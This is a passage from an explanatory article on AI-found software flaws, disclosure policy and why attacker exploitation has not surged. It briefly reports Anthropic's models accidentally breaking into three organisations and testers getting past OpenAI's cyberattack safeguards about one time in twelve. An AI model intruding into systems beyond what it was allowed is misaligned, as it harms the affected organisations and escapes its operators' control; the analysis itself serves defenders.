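Hinton reports that some other researchers have given up on embargoes and now publish a flaw as soon as they find it, arguing that if one AI can find it, any AI can. Users can then disconnect the affected system or switch off the vulnerable feature while they wait for a patch. But the argument assumes that attackers already know about the flaw or soon will. If they don't, immediate publication reveals it to all of them before a patch exists. curl's compromise, which keeps only the serious flaws secret, limits that harm.

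Defenders can also protect a system before its patch arrives, for instance with a filter that blocks malicious files. Talos is part of Cisco and recommends two Cisco products for this, so its advice calls for some caution, but the idea is sound. Such a filter would help the hospital more than a faster patch release would, as long as someone can write it correctly in a day or two.

### Why there has been no larger surge

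Delay is probably part of the explanation. If October's flaws follow VulnCheck's 80-day median, more than half of those that attackers eventually use would have shown no sign of exploitation by early December. The US government adds a flaw to its list only once it has evidence of an attack, which adds to the delay. But the surge in Microsoft's patches began in June, so attackers had several months to use the flaws patched early on before Talos reported a rise of only 37%.

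Poor detection could hide some attacks too. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models accidentally broke into told the company they hadn't noticed. A spy who copies files may go unnoticed for years. Ransomware is harder to miss because the victim's systems stop working and the attacker demands money. A very large hidden rise in ransomware therefore seems unlikely.

Attackers also mostly lack the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that when testers tried to get round its safeguards against cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, but OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. The NCSC says the attackers it has seen rely on cheap open models or illegally resold access. This would explain why their agents are good at finding old mistakes but haven't discovered anything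 new. It would also mean the calm is temporary, since Anthropic expected many other developers to match Mythos Preview between this December and next June.

Attackers seem to use AI-discovered flaws about as often as any others. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found signs of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, and gives a ratio of 1.4% for newly exploited flaws to all published ones. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Garrity's view that frontier models are so far "more likely to give cyber defenders an advantage" by letting software makers find flaws first. The 1.3% figure is the main evidence for this view, but it is not a sign that AI-assisted defence protects people especially well.

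The share of flaws exploited by the day of publication fell to 23.4% this year, but it may have fallen only because the 2025 figure was unusually high. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives the 2024 share as 23.6%, almost the same as this year's. The fall is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that defenders are finding flaws first.

Talos offers an explanation that fits the evidence better than any of these. Attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they can use the same ones against many organisations, so once they have enough, more are of little use. On this view, most of the new patches repair flaws that nobody would have exploited, at least while easier routes remain open.

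Talos also expects the surge in discoveries to end once AI has worked through decades of old code and developers use it to check new code before release. It compares the surge to that of a type of flaw first recognised by researchers in 2000. Discoveries of that flaw peaked in 2005 and then declined. The comparison may be too hopeful, because developers could learn to avoid one well-understood mistake, while AI is finding many kinds at once and writing new code faster than people can review it.

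If defenders close the easy routes, attackers will have more reason to look for new flaws, and by then they may have better models for finding them. For now, more than a third of the flaws under active attack date from 2025 or earlier, so many organisations may benefit most from installing a patch released last year.
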